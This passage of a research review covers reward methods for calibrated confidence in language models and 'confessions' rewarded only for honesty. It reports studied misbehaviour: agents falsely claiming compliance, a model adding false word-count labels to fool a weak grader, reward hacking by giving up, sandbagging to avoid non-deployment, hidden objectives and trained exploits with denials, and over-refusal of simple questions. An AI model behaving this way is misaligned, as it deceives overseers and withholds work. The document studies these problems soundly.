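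3. Each stated confidence q earns −|q − T|, where the target T = ½g + ½a is halfway between the group's accuracy and the result of that response.
4. The trainer converts each kind of reward into an advantage, by subtracting the group's average for that reward and dividing by its standard deviation.
5. The answer's advantage adjusts only the probabilities of the tokens in the reasoning and answer, and the confidence's advantage adjusts only those of the tokens in the confidence. This is the masked gradient.

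Suppose a group has only four responses, two of them right. The table compares the advantages under the two methods, assuming that RLCR standardises its single reward in the same way.

| Answer | Stated confidence | RLCR, whole response | DCPO, answer | DCPO, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | +1.05 | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| Right | 0.6 | +0.85 | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | −1.39 | −1.00 | −1.73 |
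| Wrong | 0.4 | −0.51 | −1.00 | +0.58 |

In the last response, the model was wrong but fairly cautious, reporting a confidence of 0.4. RLCR makes that report less likely in that situation because the whole response scored below average, while DCPO makes it more likely.

RLCR can still teach the right confidence. The answer is already fixed when the model states its confidence, so the reward for correctness is the same whichever number it states. That reward adds noise to what the model learns about reporting, but over many responses it doesn't consistently push the stated confidence up or down. The Brier score also changes what the model learns about answering, because an answer with probability p of being right earns an expected reward of p² instead of p. In theory, separation should therefore affect accuracy more than calibration.

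### The conflict between accuracy and calibration

Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that the two goals pull against each other. For a given question, let R(y) be 1 if response y is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let φ(y) be the confidence that goes with it. The model's accuracy t is the average of R over its responses, and its confidence c is the average of φ. The result has two main assumptions:

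- The model is overconfident, so c is greater than t.
- Right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so the covariance of R and φ is positive.

Let J_acc be accuracy and J_cal be minus a penalty ℓ(c, t) for the gap between confidence and accuracy. Then

⟨∇J_acc, ∇J_cal⟩ = −(∂ℓ/∂c) · Cov(R, φ) < 0

The left side compares the direction of change that most improves accuracy with the one that most improves calibration. It is negative, so a small step in either of these directions improves one and worsens the other.

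For example, suppose a model is right half the time, with a confidence of 0.9 when it is right and 0.7 when it is wrong, so its average confidence is 0.8. If training raises its accuracy to 0.6 and leaves those two confidence levels unchanged, its average confidence becomes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.82. The gap between average confidence and accuracy shrinks from 0.30 to 0.22. It would appear to grow to 0.32 if the new confidence were compared with the old accuracy of 0.5.

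The proof finds a conflict because it treats accuracy as a fixed target when calculating how to improve calibration. If one lets the target move, as the definition of J_cal allows, the result changes. With a squared penalty, the expression becomes

2(c − t) · (Var(R) − Cov(R, φ))

This is never negative for an overconfident model, because the covariance can't exceed the variance when all confidences lie between 0 and 1. An overconfident model can become better calibrated by becoming more accurate.

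A narrower conflict remains, because a model can lower its average confidence by giving more low-confidence responses, which are more often wrong. This can't happen if the confidence reward can't affect the choice of answer, which is a good reason for DCPO's masked gradient. The conflict doesn't contradict the proof by Damani and colleagues that RLCR's reward is highest for the most accurate answer with an honest report, because two goals can share a best solution and still conflict during training.

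### The mathematics results

Ma and colleagues compared the methods on MATH-500 and on two years each of the AIME and AMC contests. The table gives averages over the five benchmarks for stated confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO, each answer's own result as target | 58.7% | 0.138 |
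| DCPO, group accuracy as target | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| DCPO without separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

RLCR achieved about 95% of DCPO's reduction in calibration error without training the report separately, so most of the reduction comes from rewarding calibration rather than from separation. The fairest test of separation compares RLCR with the version of DCPO that also uses each answer's own result as the target. That version's calibration error (ECE) was 0.138, almost the same as RLCR's, and its accuracy was 2.2 points higher.

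Training the report separately helped accuracy more than calibration. The correctness-only model scored 57.4% when prompted to give its confidence, which it hadn't been trained to do, and 60.4% otherwise. Compared with the 60.4%, DCPO lost no accuracy and RLCR lost about four points. With the larger Qwen3-14B, average accuracy was 64.3% for correctness-only training, 59.8% for RLCR and 64.5% for DCPO. ECE was about 0.14 for both RLCR and DCPO.

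RLCR lost accuracy mostly on the hardest questions. On MATH-500 it scored 90.2%, compared with 90.4% for the correctness-only model without a confidence request. On AIME 2024 the scores were 32.8% and 42.5%. RLCR's reward may explain this, because it gives a model little for getting slightly better at questions it usually gets wrong. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. With a reward for correctness alone, each improvement adds 0.1.

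These comparisons use few problems. Each AIME contest has only 30, so consistently solving one more raises the five-benchmark average by two thirds of a point.

### Why removing separation looked so harmful

The last row of the table seems to contradict this account, since removing separation from DCPO doubled its ECE, from 0.128 to 0.258. Ma and colleagues conclude that combining the objectives causes strong interference. But combining them can't be enough to produce an error that large, because RLCR also combines them and its ECE was 0.139.

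The unseparated DCPO also differs from RLCR in using absolute error instead of squared error and in mixing the group's accuracy into the target. The mixed target is probably not the cause. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) used the same target in a single combined reward with squared error. Its 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.059 on mathematics problems, compared with 0.092 for RLCR, with about the same accuracy (78.9% and 78.6%). At 30 billion parameters, the two methods were almost equally well calibrated.

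That leaves absolute error, or some detail of the training, as the likelier cause. The ablation shows that DCPO's particular rewards worked badly when combined, but not that every combined reward would.

Training details can change the results this much. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on Qwen3-8B, with three training runs for each method, longer responses and a different mix of tests.

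| Training | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics ECE | Code accuracy | Code ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 70.6% | 0.199 | 58.1% | 0.182 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 55.3% | 0.075 |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.217 | 57.6% | 0.153 |

DCPO was again more accurate than RLCR, by 4 points on mathematics and 2 on code. But its calibration was worse than RLCR's on both, and on mathematics it was no better than that of the model trained only for correctness. In single runs on a smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, DCPO was less accurate than RLCR (65.1% against 66.3%). Separation therefore usually improves accuracy, but it has no consistent effect on calibration.

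### An improper reward and shared parameters

DCPO's confidence reward isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in its answer and also gets the question right in 70% of its responses. The target is 0.35 + 0.5 = 0.85 if this answer is right, and 0.35 if it is wrong. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected error of

0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.21

Reporting 0.85 gives an expected absolute error of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the model scores better by exaggerating. If both figures were 0.3, its best report would be 0.15. Absolute error favours the median of the possible targets rather than their mean, so it pushes reports above 0.5 higher and reports below 0.5 lower.

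Ma and colleagues prove that separately trained confidence will match accuracy on average, but their theorem assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, so it doesn't cover the reward they used. Fan and colleagues' results on code are consistent with the objection. DCPO's ECE and Brier score were equal, at 0.153, as they would be if it reported only confidences of 0 or 1. RLCR, which uses squared error, had an ECE of 0.075 and a Brier score of 0.146.

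The choice of rule may matter less in practice. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained an agent on recorded attempts at online shopping tasks with six different confidence rewards. AUROC was 0.839 with absolute error and between 0.828 and 0.882 with three proper rules, differences within the margin of error. But AUROC would be the same if the agent reported 0.85 instead of 0.7 and 0.15 instead of 0.3, so this test couldn't detect such exaggeration.

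The other objection is that DCPO rewards confidence and answers separately but trains both in the same model, so training the confidence can still change the answers. When Ma and colleagues trained the confidence off-policy, on responses the current model hadn't produced, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 56.3%. They attribute the drop to interference with the reasoning the model had already learned. The masked gradient removes any reward for changing the answer to suit the confidence, but it can't prevent accidental changes.

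### Stating the confidence first

All these methods ask for confidence after the answer. *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the model state its chance of success first, so that a user can stop it or send the question to a stronger model. The paper's method, CoCA, scores the stated confidence by its squared error against the share of the model's responses to that question that are correct. Like DCPO, it rewards the confidence and the answer separately. On mathematics questions, CoCA used about 10 tokens to produce a confidence, compared with 840 for RLCR.

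A model that has written down a 0.05 chance of success might then try less hard, which would make its forecast come true. CoCA limits the reward for this because each answer is only a small part of the group's success rate.

Li and colleagues tested separation directly by training the same 7-billion-parameter model with separate and combined rewards, using only mathematics problems.

| Test | Separate: accuracy | Separate: ECE | Combined: accuracy | Combined: ECE |
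|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 49.9% | 0.12 | 52.8% | 0.09 |
| Code | 77.5% | 0.15 | 77.4% | 0.23 |
| Factual questions | 29.0% | 0.22 | 29.2% | 0.24 |

The combined reward gave better accuracy and calibration on mathematics, while separation improved calibration on code. This is almost the reverse of DCPO's results, where separation helped accuracy and left calibration much the same. The mathematics average again includes two AIME contests with 30 problems each, so the difference in accuracy may be partly due to chance.

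In another experiment, the model was trained first for accuracy and then only for confidence. In the second stage, its responses became much shorter and it began to refuse simple questions. When asked for the value of x that makes two given vectors parallel, it stated a confidence of 0.003 and replied that it needed more context. Separating the rewards into two stages didn't prevent this, because the model's answers could still change in the second stage, when correct answers were no longer rewarded.

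Finlay and colleagues ask the model for its confidence both before and after it reasons, and combine all the rewards into one. For their 7-billion-parameter model, the second report had an ECE of 0.028, half that of the best single-report method, and accuracy was within a point of that from training on correctness alone. But they had to train the first report by itself for the first 400 of the 500 steps. Otherwise, the model learned very little about how to make the first report and settled on a handful of values, because the combined reward varied so much with correctness. DCPO and CoCA standardise each reward separately, which should reduce this problem.

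### Training the confidence directly

A stated number is hard to train for another reason. If a model states 0.9 and earns a poor reward, the trainer learns that 0.9 was a bad choice but not how far to lower it. Fan and colleagues avoid this in a method called CREDO. They add two tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low, and define the confidence as

c = P(high) / (P(high) + P(low))

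using the probabilities that the model gives the two tokens after its answer. Because c changes smoothly with the model's parameters, the trainer can calculate exactly how to adjust them to reduce the squared error.

In one training run, CREDO had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094 on mathematics and 0.052 on code, with accuracies of 75.3% and 61.4%. When the researchers kept the two tokens but trained them only through a reward rather than directly, ECE rose to 0.262 and 0.187. Both versions trained the answer and the confidence on separate signals, so separation can't explain the large improvement from direct training.

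CREDO's confidences are also much easier to use in a threshold rule. On mathematics, they gave 372 possible thresholds, against 22 for DCPO and 15 for RLCR, because the DCPO and RLCR models kept stating the same few numbers. On code, half of DCPO's answers shared its highest confidence, so no threshold could separate them.

CREDO doesn't fully separate the report from the answer. The model learns more from an answer when the result is further from its confidence, as when a confident answer turns out to be wrong. This weighting changes how strongly training encourages or discourages an answer, but not which of the two it does. Without the weighting, accuracy fell to 72.1% on mathematics and 57.2% on code, so letting the report influence how the model learned to answer improved accuracy, at least in this single run.

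### Agents that use tools

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of tools on overconfidence depends on the tool. It measured the average confidence of a 3-billion-parameter model on questions that the model got wrong. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, this was 0.88 without tools and 0.95 after training with web search. On MATH-500, it was 0.97 without tools and 0.89 after training with a code interpreter. The paper suggests that an agent can tell that something is wrong when its program crashes, while a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant.

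They then trained search agents with several combined rewards. RLCR gives the Brier score the same weight as correctness, and a second version gives it a third of that weight. Their own version, MSCR, pays

1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) for a right answer and −β₂q² for a wrong one

so that even the least confident right answer earns at least 1 more than any wrong one. If β₁ and β₂ have the same value β, this equals (1 + β)a − β(q − a)², which is RLCR's reward with extra weight on correctness. Each cell in the table gives accuracy and ECE on Natural Questions.

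| Model | Correctness only | RLCR | Brier score at one third | MSCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.1%, 0.53 | 22.3%, 0.09 | 44.5%, 0.31 | 45.5%, 0.30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.7%, 0.45 | 28.5%, 0.12 | 44.2%, 0.27 | 45.5%, 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.1%, 0.36 | 65.2%, 0.22 | 67.7%, 0.28 | 69.3%, 0.24 |

RLCR gave the lowest calibration error but lowered the two smaller models' accuracy by 17 to 21 points. The larger model improved on Natural Questions, but its accuracy fell from 40.7% to 24.4% on SimpleQA-verified, a set of unfamiliar factual questions. The researchers describe this as reward hacking. RLCR never makes a sure failure more rewarding than an attempt, but a small chance of success adds so little reward that a model may stop trying. Putting more weight on correctness preserved nearly all the accuracy without training the report separately, but lost much of the improvement in calibration.

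In the experiment closest to long tasks, Hathidara trained a 7-billion-parameter agent in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. At every step, the agent chose an action and stated its confidence that it would complete the task. The training signal for each step was the sum of the whole attempt's result and a score for that confidence. With four versions of the reward, ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the agent still completed about 20% of tasks. A control without the confidence score had an ECE of 0.43.

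Much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. The agent's average confidence fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, since failed attempts lasted much longer, so an agent that always reported 0.057 would have had an ECE near zero. But the agent also got better at recognising which tasks it would fail, and AUROC in the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. It did not get better at recognising which of several attempts at the same task would fail.

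The steady success rate is weaker evidence that a combined reward is harmless. The control completed 18.8% of tasks after training, compared with 20.1% for the untrained agent, so training hadn't improved performance. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether a confidence reward would hold back an agent that was learning to do the tasks better.

### Whether separation is needed

Models can become less overconfident without separate rewards. RLCR, Hathidara's agent, and the combined rewards of Finlay and colleagues all greatly reduced calibration error without them. When other conditions were similar, separating the rewards sometimes improved calibration and sometimes made it worse.

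Training the report separately helps accuracy on hard questions more dependably than it reduces overconfidence, but other methods also help accuracy. One is to give correctness more weight, as MSCR does. Another is to compare the confidence with the group's success rate, which a model can hardly change by giving up on one answer. With Finlay and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model, RLCR reduced accuracy on GPQA's science questions from 59.9% to 42.8%. A combined reward that used the group's success rate as its target kept accuracy at 58.8% and had a lower calibration error than RLCR (0.090 against 0.130).

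A developer who can't accept any loss of accuracy can go further than DCPO and use a second model. Damani and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen 2.5 to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. On mathematics, the second model's ECE was 0.10, the same as RLCR's, and its AUROC was higher, at 0.78 against 0.67. After training on HotpotQA, it was somewhat worse than RLCR on unfamiliar datasets, with an ECE of 0.24 against 0.21. The second model can't make the answers less accurate, because it shares no parameters with the model that gives them, but both training and use take more compute.

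In all these experiments the trainer could check the answer, so a false report of confidence lost reward whether or not the report was trained separately. The case for separate training is stronger when a report could reveal a fault the grader missed, as in confessions, where the trainer rewards a model's report on its own conduct only for honesty.

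## Reports on the agent's own conduct that are rewarded only for honesty

An agent that finishes a long task usually reports on what it did. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined these reports in runs where the agent had broken a rule. In 12 of 20 of these runs, Gemma 4 26B, an open Google model, falsely reported that it had complied, while Qwen 3.8 27B did so in none of its 10. Ordinary training can encourage false reports, because a grader that misses a violation will probably also reward a report that hides it.

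In December 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried to remove this incentive. They trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second report, called a confession, which earns its own reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. The model answers the user as usual.
2. A system message asks it for a confession about that answer.
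3. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have satisfied, judges whether it satisfied each one, and lists any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate reward model scores the confession on whether the list is complete, the judgements are accurate and the uncertainties are all there.

The confession's score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model can earn both rewards by cheating and then admitting it. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, a quarter of the training episodes rewarded the confession and the rest rewarded the task.

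The reward model doesn't need advance information about whether the answer complied. This matters because a developer who could detect every violation would penalise violations directly.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a letter from a famous chef who is trying a new sport, with sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. In its private reasoning, the model writes that exact counts are hard and settles for an approximation. It then writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which may satisfy a grader that is bad at counting. In its confession, the model reports that it described the sport as requested but failed on the word counts, and that the first sentence doesn't appear to have 12 words. The published paraphrase of the confession describes the labels as part of a failed attempt and doesn't mention that they could mislead a grader.

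### How often the model confessed

OpenAI tested the model on unfamiliar tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as hallucinating, ignoring instructions and cheating. On average, it misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. Because the total includes cases where it behaved well, the share of misbehaviour it left unconfessed was higher. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, that share would be 22%. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour in 11 of 12 evaluations.

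A model that confessed to everything would never miss a violation, so false confessions matter too. The summary gives both missed violations and false confessions for five hallucination tests, in shares that add up to 95.3%.

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but it also confessed in about a fifth of the cases where it hadn't hallucinated. A user who rejected every answer with a confession would discard 11 sound answers for every 39 bad ones.

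OpenAI also trained a control model the same way but without rewarding confessions. The control confessed to much of its misbehaviour when asked, and the confession-trained model did somewhat better. The newsletter says the trained model is much more likely to confess than the default one, but the chart it reproduces compares confessions with what the model volunteers in its main answer. Much of that difference could come from asking for a separate report rather than from how the report is rewarded.

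### Reported uncertainty

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares confessions from before and after a newer training run. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to list the misbehaviour as a failure to meet an objective and less likely to say it was unsure whether it had misbehaved.

This change is an improvement only if the model can tell when it has misbehaved and hasn't just become more self-critical. Reassuringly, when the model had not misbehaved, training changed its confessions little, and most of them correctly denied the misbehaviour or didn't mention it. However, Gabriel Wu, one of the researchers, said that false confessions became slightly more common on some evaluations in the original experiment.

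None of this shows whether the model's uncertainty is calibrated. A model with a credence of 0.3 that it broke an instruction and one with a credence of 0.7 could both list the matter as uncertain, and a reader couldn't tell them apart. Rewarding a numerical confidence avoids this problem, but the trainer then needs to know which answers were right.

The newer training seemed to make confessions worse in one evaluation, which tested for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly) by telling the model that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but left out the part that would concern a developer most, which is that it did so to avoid being barred from deployment.

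### Whether honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward

A model that learns to fool the grader of its answers might also learn to fool the grader of its confessions. Barak and colleagues hypothesize that honesty is the "path of least resistance", meaning the easiest way to earn a high confession reward.

They imagine a programming task that the model has a 10% chance of solving properly and a 50% chance of passing by cheating. If only passing earns a reward, the model does better by cheating. Even if a false denial would fool the confession grader half the time, the model should still confess as long as the grader would accept a true confession more often than that. That seems likely, because the model can point to the line where it cheated, and checking one admission is much easier than searching a whole program for faults.

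To test the idea, OpenAI used a weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions on tasks with word counts. The model being trained learned to exploit the grader with false labels like those in the chef's letter. Its answers scored higher with the weak grader but lower with a stronger one. Yet its confessions became more accurate, until they reported nearly all its failures.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to cheat on its answers without learning to lie in its confessions. It doesn't show that the confession reward was the cause, because OpenAI didn't repeat the training without that reward. The researchers expect that the confessions' accuracy would have stayed flat without it. Samuel Marks, who studies model honesty at Anthropic, thinks it might have improved anyway, because he has seen no sign that models become more secretive about cheating as they learn to do it.

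The hypothesis is weakest when the grader is unlikely to notice an omission. Suppose a model has tampered with a measurement so subtly that the grader has a 0.1% chance of noticing. If the model explains the tampering, there is a 5% chance that the grader will misunderstand and mark the confession as inaccurate. With a reward of 1 for an accepted confession, the expected reward is 0.95 for telling the truth and 0.999 for mentioning only a few minor faults. A bonus of 0.06 for any serious admission that the grader accepts would give the truth the higher expected reward, since 0.95 × 1.06 = 1.007. But it would also reward the model for inventing serious faults that the grader would believe.

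The newsletter warns that confessions may lose their value if developers use them to train away bad behaviour, because this favours models that misbehave and hide it as well as models that behave well. Keeping the two rewards apart within each episode doesn't prevent this, since a model that cared about how developers would later change it would still have a reason to conceal its misbehaviour.

### Mistakes the model doesn't know about

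According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. If a model believes that a bridge opened in 1931 when it opened in 1932, it will give the wrong date and then sincerely report that its answer was accurate. Rewarding the report separately can remove a motive to overstate how well the answer went, but it doesn't correct the model's belief about the date.

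A model can sometimes find its mistake by checking, and an honesty reward may encourage it to check. A small-scale reproduction of OpenAI's work tested several models without confession training on the word-count task. Telling them to number every word before writing the confession eliminated most of the false confessions. Larger models also counted the words more often without being told to. The instruction might have made the models more honest by signalling that someone would check, but for models this small, they more likely hadn't known their sentences were the wrong length.

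The reproduction also trained Qwen3-8B for 100 steps. A weaker model graded the answers, and a word-counting program scored the confessions. The model's confessions became more honest, although only 3% to 10% of its answers met the word counts. This confirms that separate rewards can improve reports while the answers stay bad. It doesn't test whether honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward, because the model couldn't fool the program that scored its confessions. The model also didn't discover the false labels for itself, since the prompt required a word count after each sentence.

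The improvement persisted when prompts warned the model that failed answers would count against it. When a prompt told the model to claim full compliance regardless of the truth, the model honestly confessed to only about 3% of its failures.

### Whether the training made the model more honest

Marks distinguishes two ways self-report training could work. It could correct a model's habit of lying, or it could create a separate channel in which the model is honest even if it lies elsewhere. He thinks there is good evidence for the first and no clear evidence yet for the second.

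In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a school-level question, falsely half the time, and then truthfully said whether its answer was correct. They then gave the original and trained models long tasks with a secret objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and told them to keep it confidential. When asked directly, the original model always denied having a secret objective, while the trained model nearly always admitted it. When the trained model had no secret objective, it falsely admitted to one at most 1% of the time.

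This experiment trained the answers and the admissions together, so it rewarded neither separately. Marks reports that training only the admissions had almost no effect. The original model already told the truth about its short answers, so there was no dishonesty to correct until the researchers also trained it to give false answers. He concludes that the training generalises to new settings only if it includes cases where the model would otherwise have lied.

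A group at Anthropic found that training on honest self-reports raised models' average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five unfamiliar settings. But training a model to make honest statements in a specially marked section worked no better than making it more honest in general and then asking it to use that section.

Marks doubts that OpenAI's training made the model more honest. OpenAI's tests gave the model an incentive to misbehave, but not clearly an incentive to lie about it afterwards. OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions in the errors they examined, either before or after training. Marks suggests that training only made the model's confessions more thorough. The researchers accept that this may be right but don't rule out a gain in honesty. They add that the evaluations used a different grader and different questions from the training, so the model probably hadn't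 just learned the training grader's preferences.

Marks's explanation fits the evidence better. If the original model had no motive to lie in its confessions, rewarding them separately could not have removed one. Greater thoroughness would still help someone who has to find the faults in an answer.

Some models habitually say things they know to be false. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Chinese models trained to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. General honesty training on unrelated subjects, including confessions to earlier deception, was among the most reliable ways to make their answers more truthful, though no method removed every falsehood. When asked to classify their own answers as true or false, the models did almost as well as an uncensored model, so they evidently had the knowledge they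 needed to report honestly.

### Reports from separate parameters

OpenAI's model uses the same parameters for answers and confessions, so training the confessions could unintentionally change the answers. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a reviewer in a small set of extra parameters that are switched on only for the review. The main model never receives the review as input.

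They tested the reviewer on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in a reward model and to deny doing so. One quirk was a preference for answers that mention countries' populations. Without the reviewer, the model admitted to none of its exploits. With it, the model identified 96.6% of the responses that contained an exploit and correctly cleared 95.3% of the rest. The ordinary Llama model, which had no information about the quirks, identified only 46.1% of the responses that contained an exploit.

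The reviewer evidently used knowledge that an outsider lacked. It may not have remembered why the model wrote a particular response, because it could also have recognised the quirks from information about them in the shared parameters. Either way, the result complements OpenAI's. Here the model had the relevant knowledge and had learned to hide it, so training the report could recover a great deal of it.

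Most agents have no such training. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four models tools for reporting their own misbehaviour as they worked. When reporting was optional, the models reported only about 16% as many cases as a GPT-5 judge thought they should have. When the prompt tied their evaluation to using the tools, the figure rose to about 147%, but the extra reports concerned minor matters, and no model reported a case of high severity. Golchin and Wetter attribute the missing reports to unwillingness, because the models were good at using tools. But a model that is good at using tools could still fail to notice that a planted hint had influenced its answer, and it would then have had nothing to report.

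The prompt encouraged models to file reports, accurate or not, whereas OpenAI's reward model checks each confession against the answer. That check matters because models can confess to things that aren't true. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no hidden goals "confessed" to wanting to maximise engagement and collect data, with details that depended largely on the question. An auditor who gets such a confession should look for the behaviour it describes before believing it.
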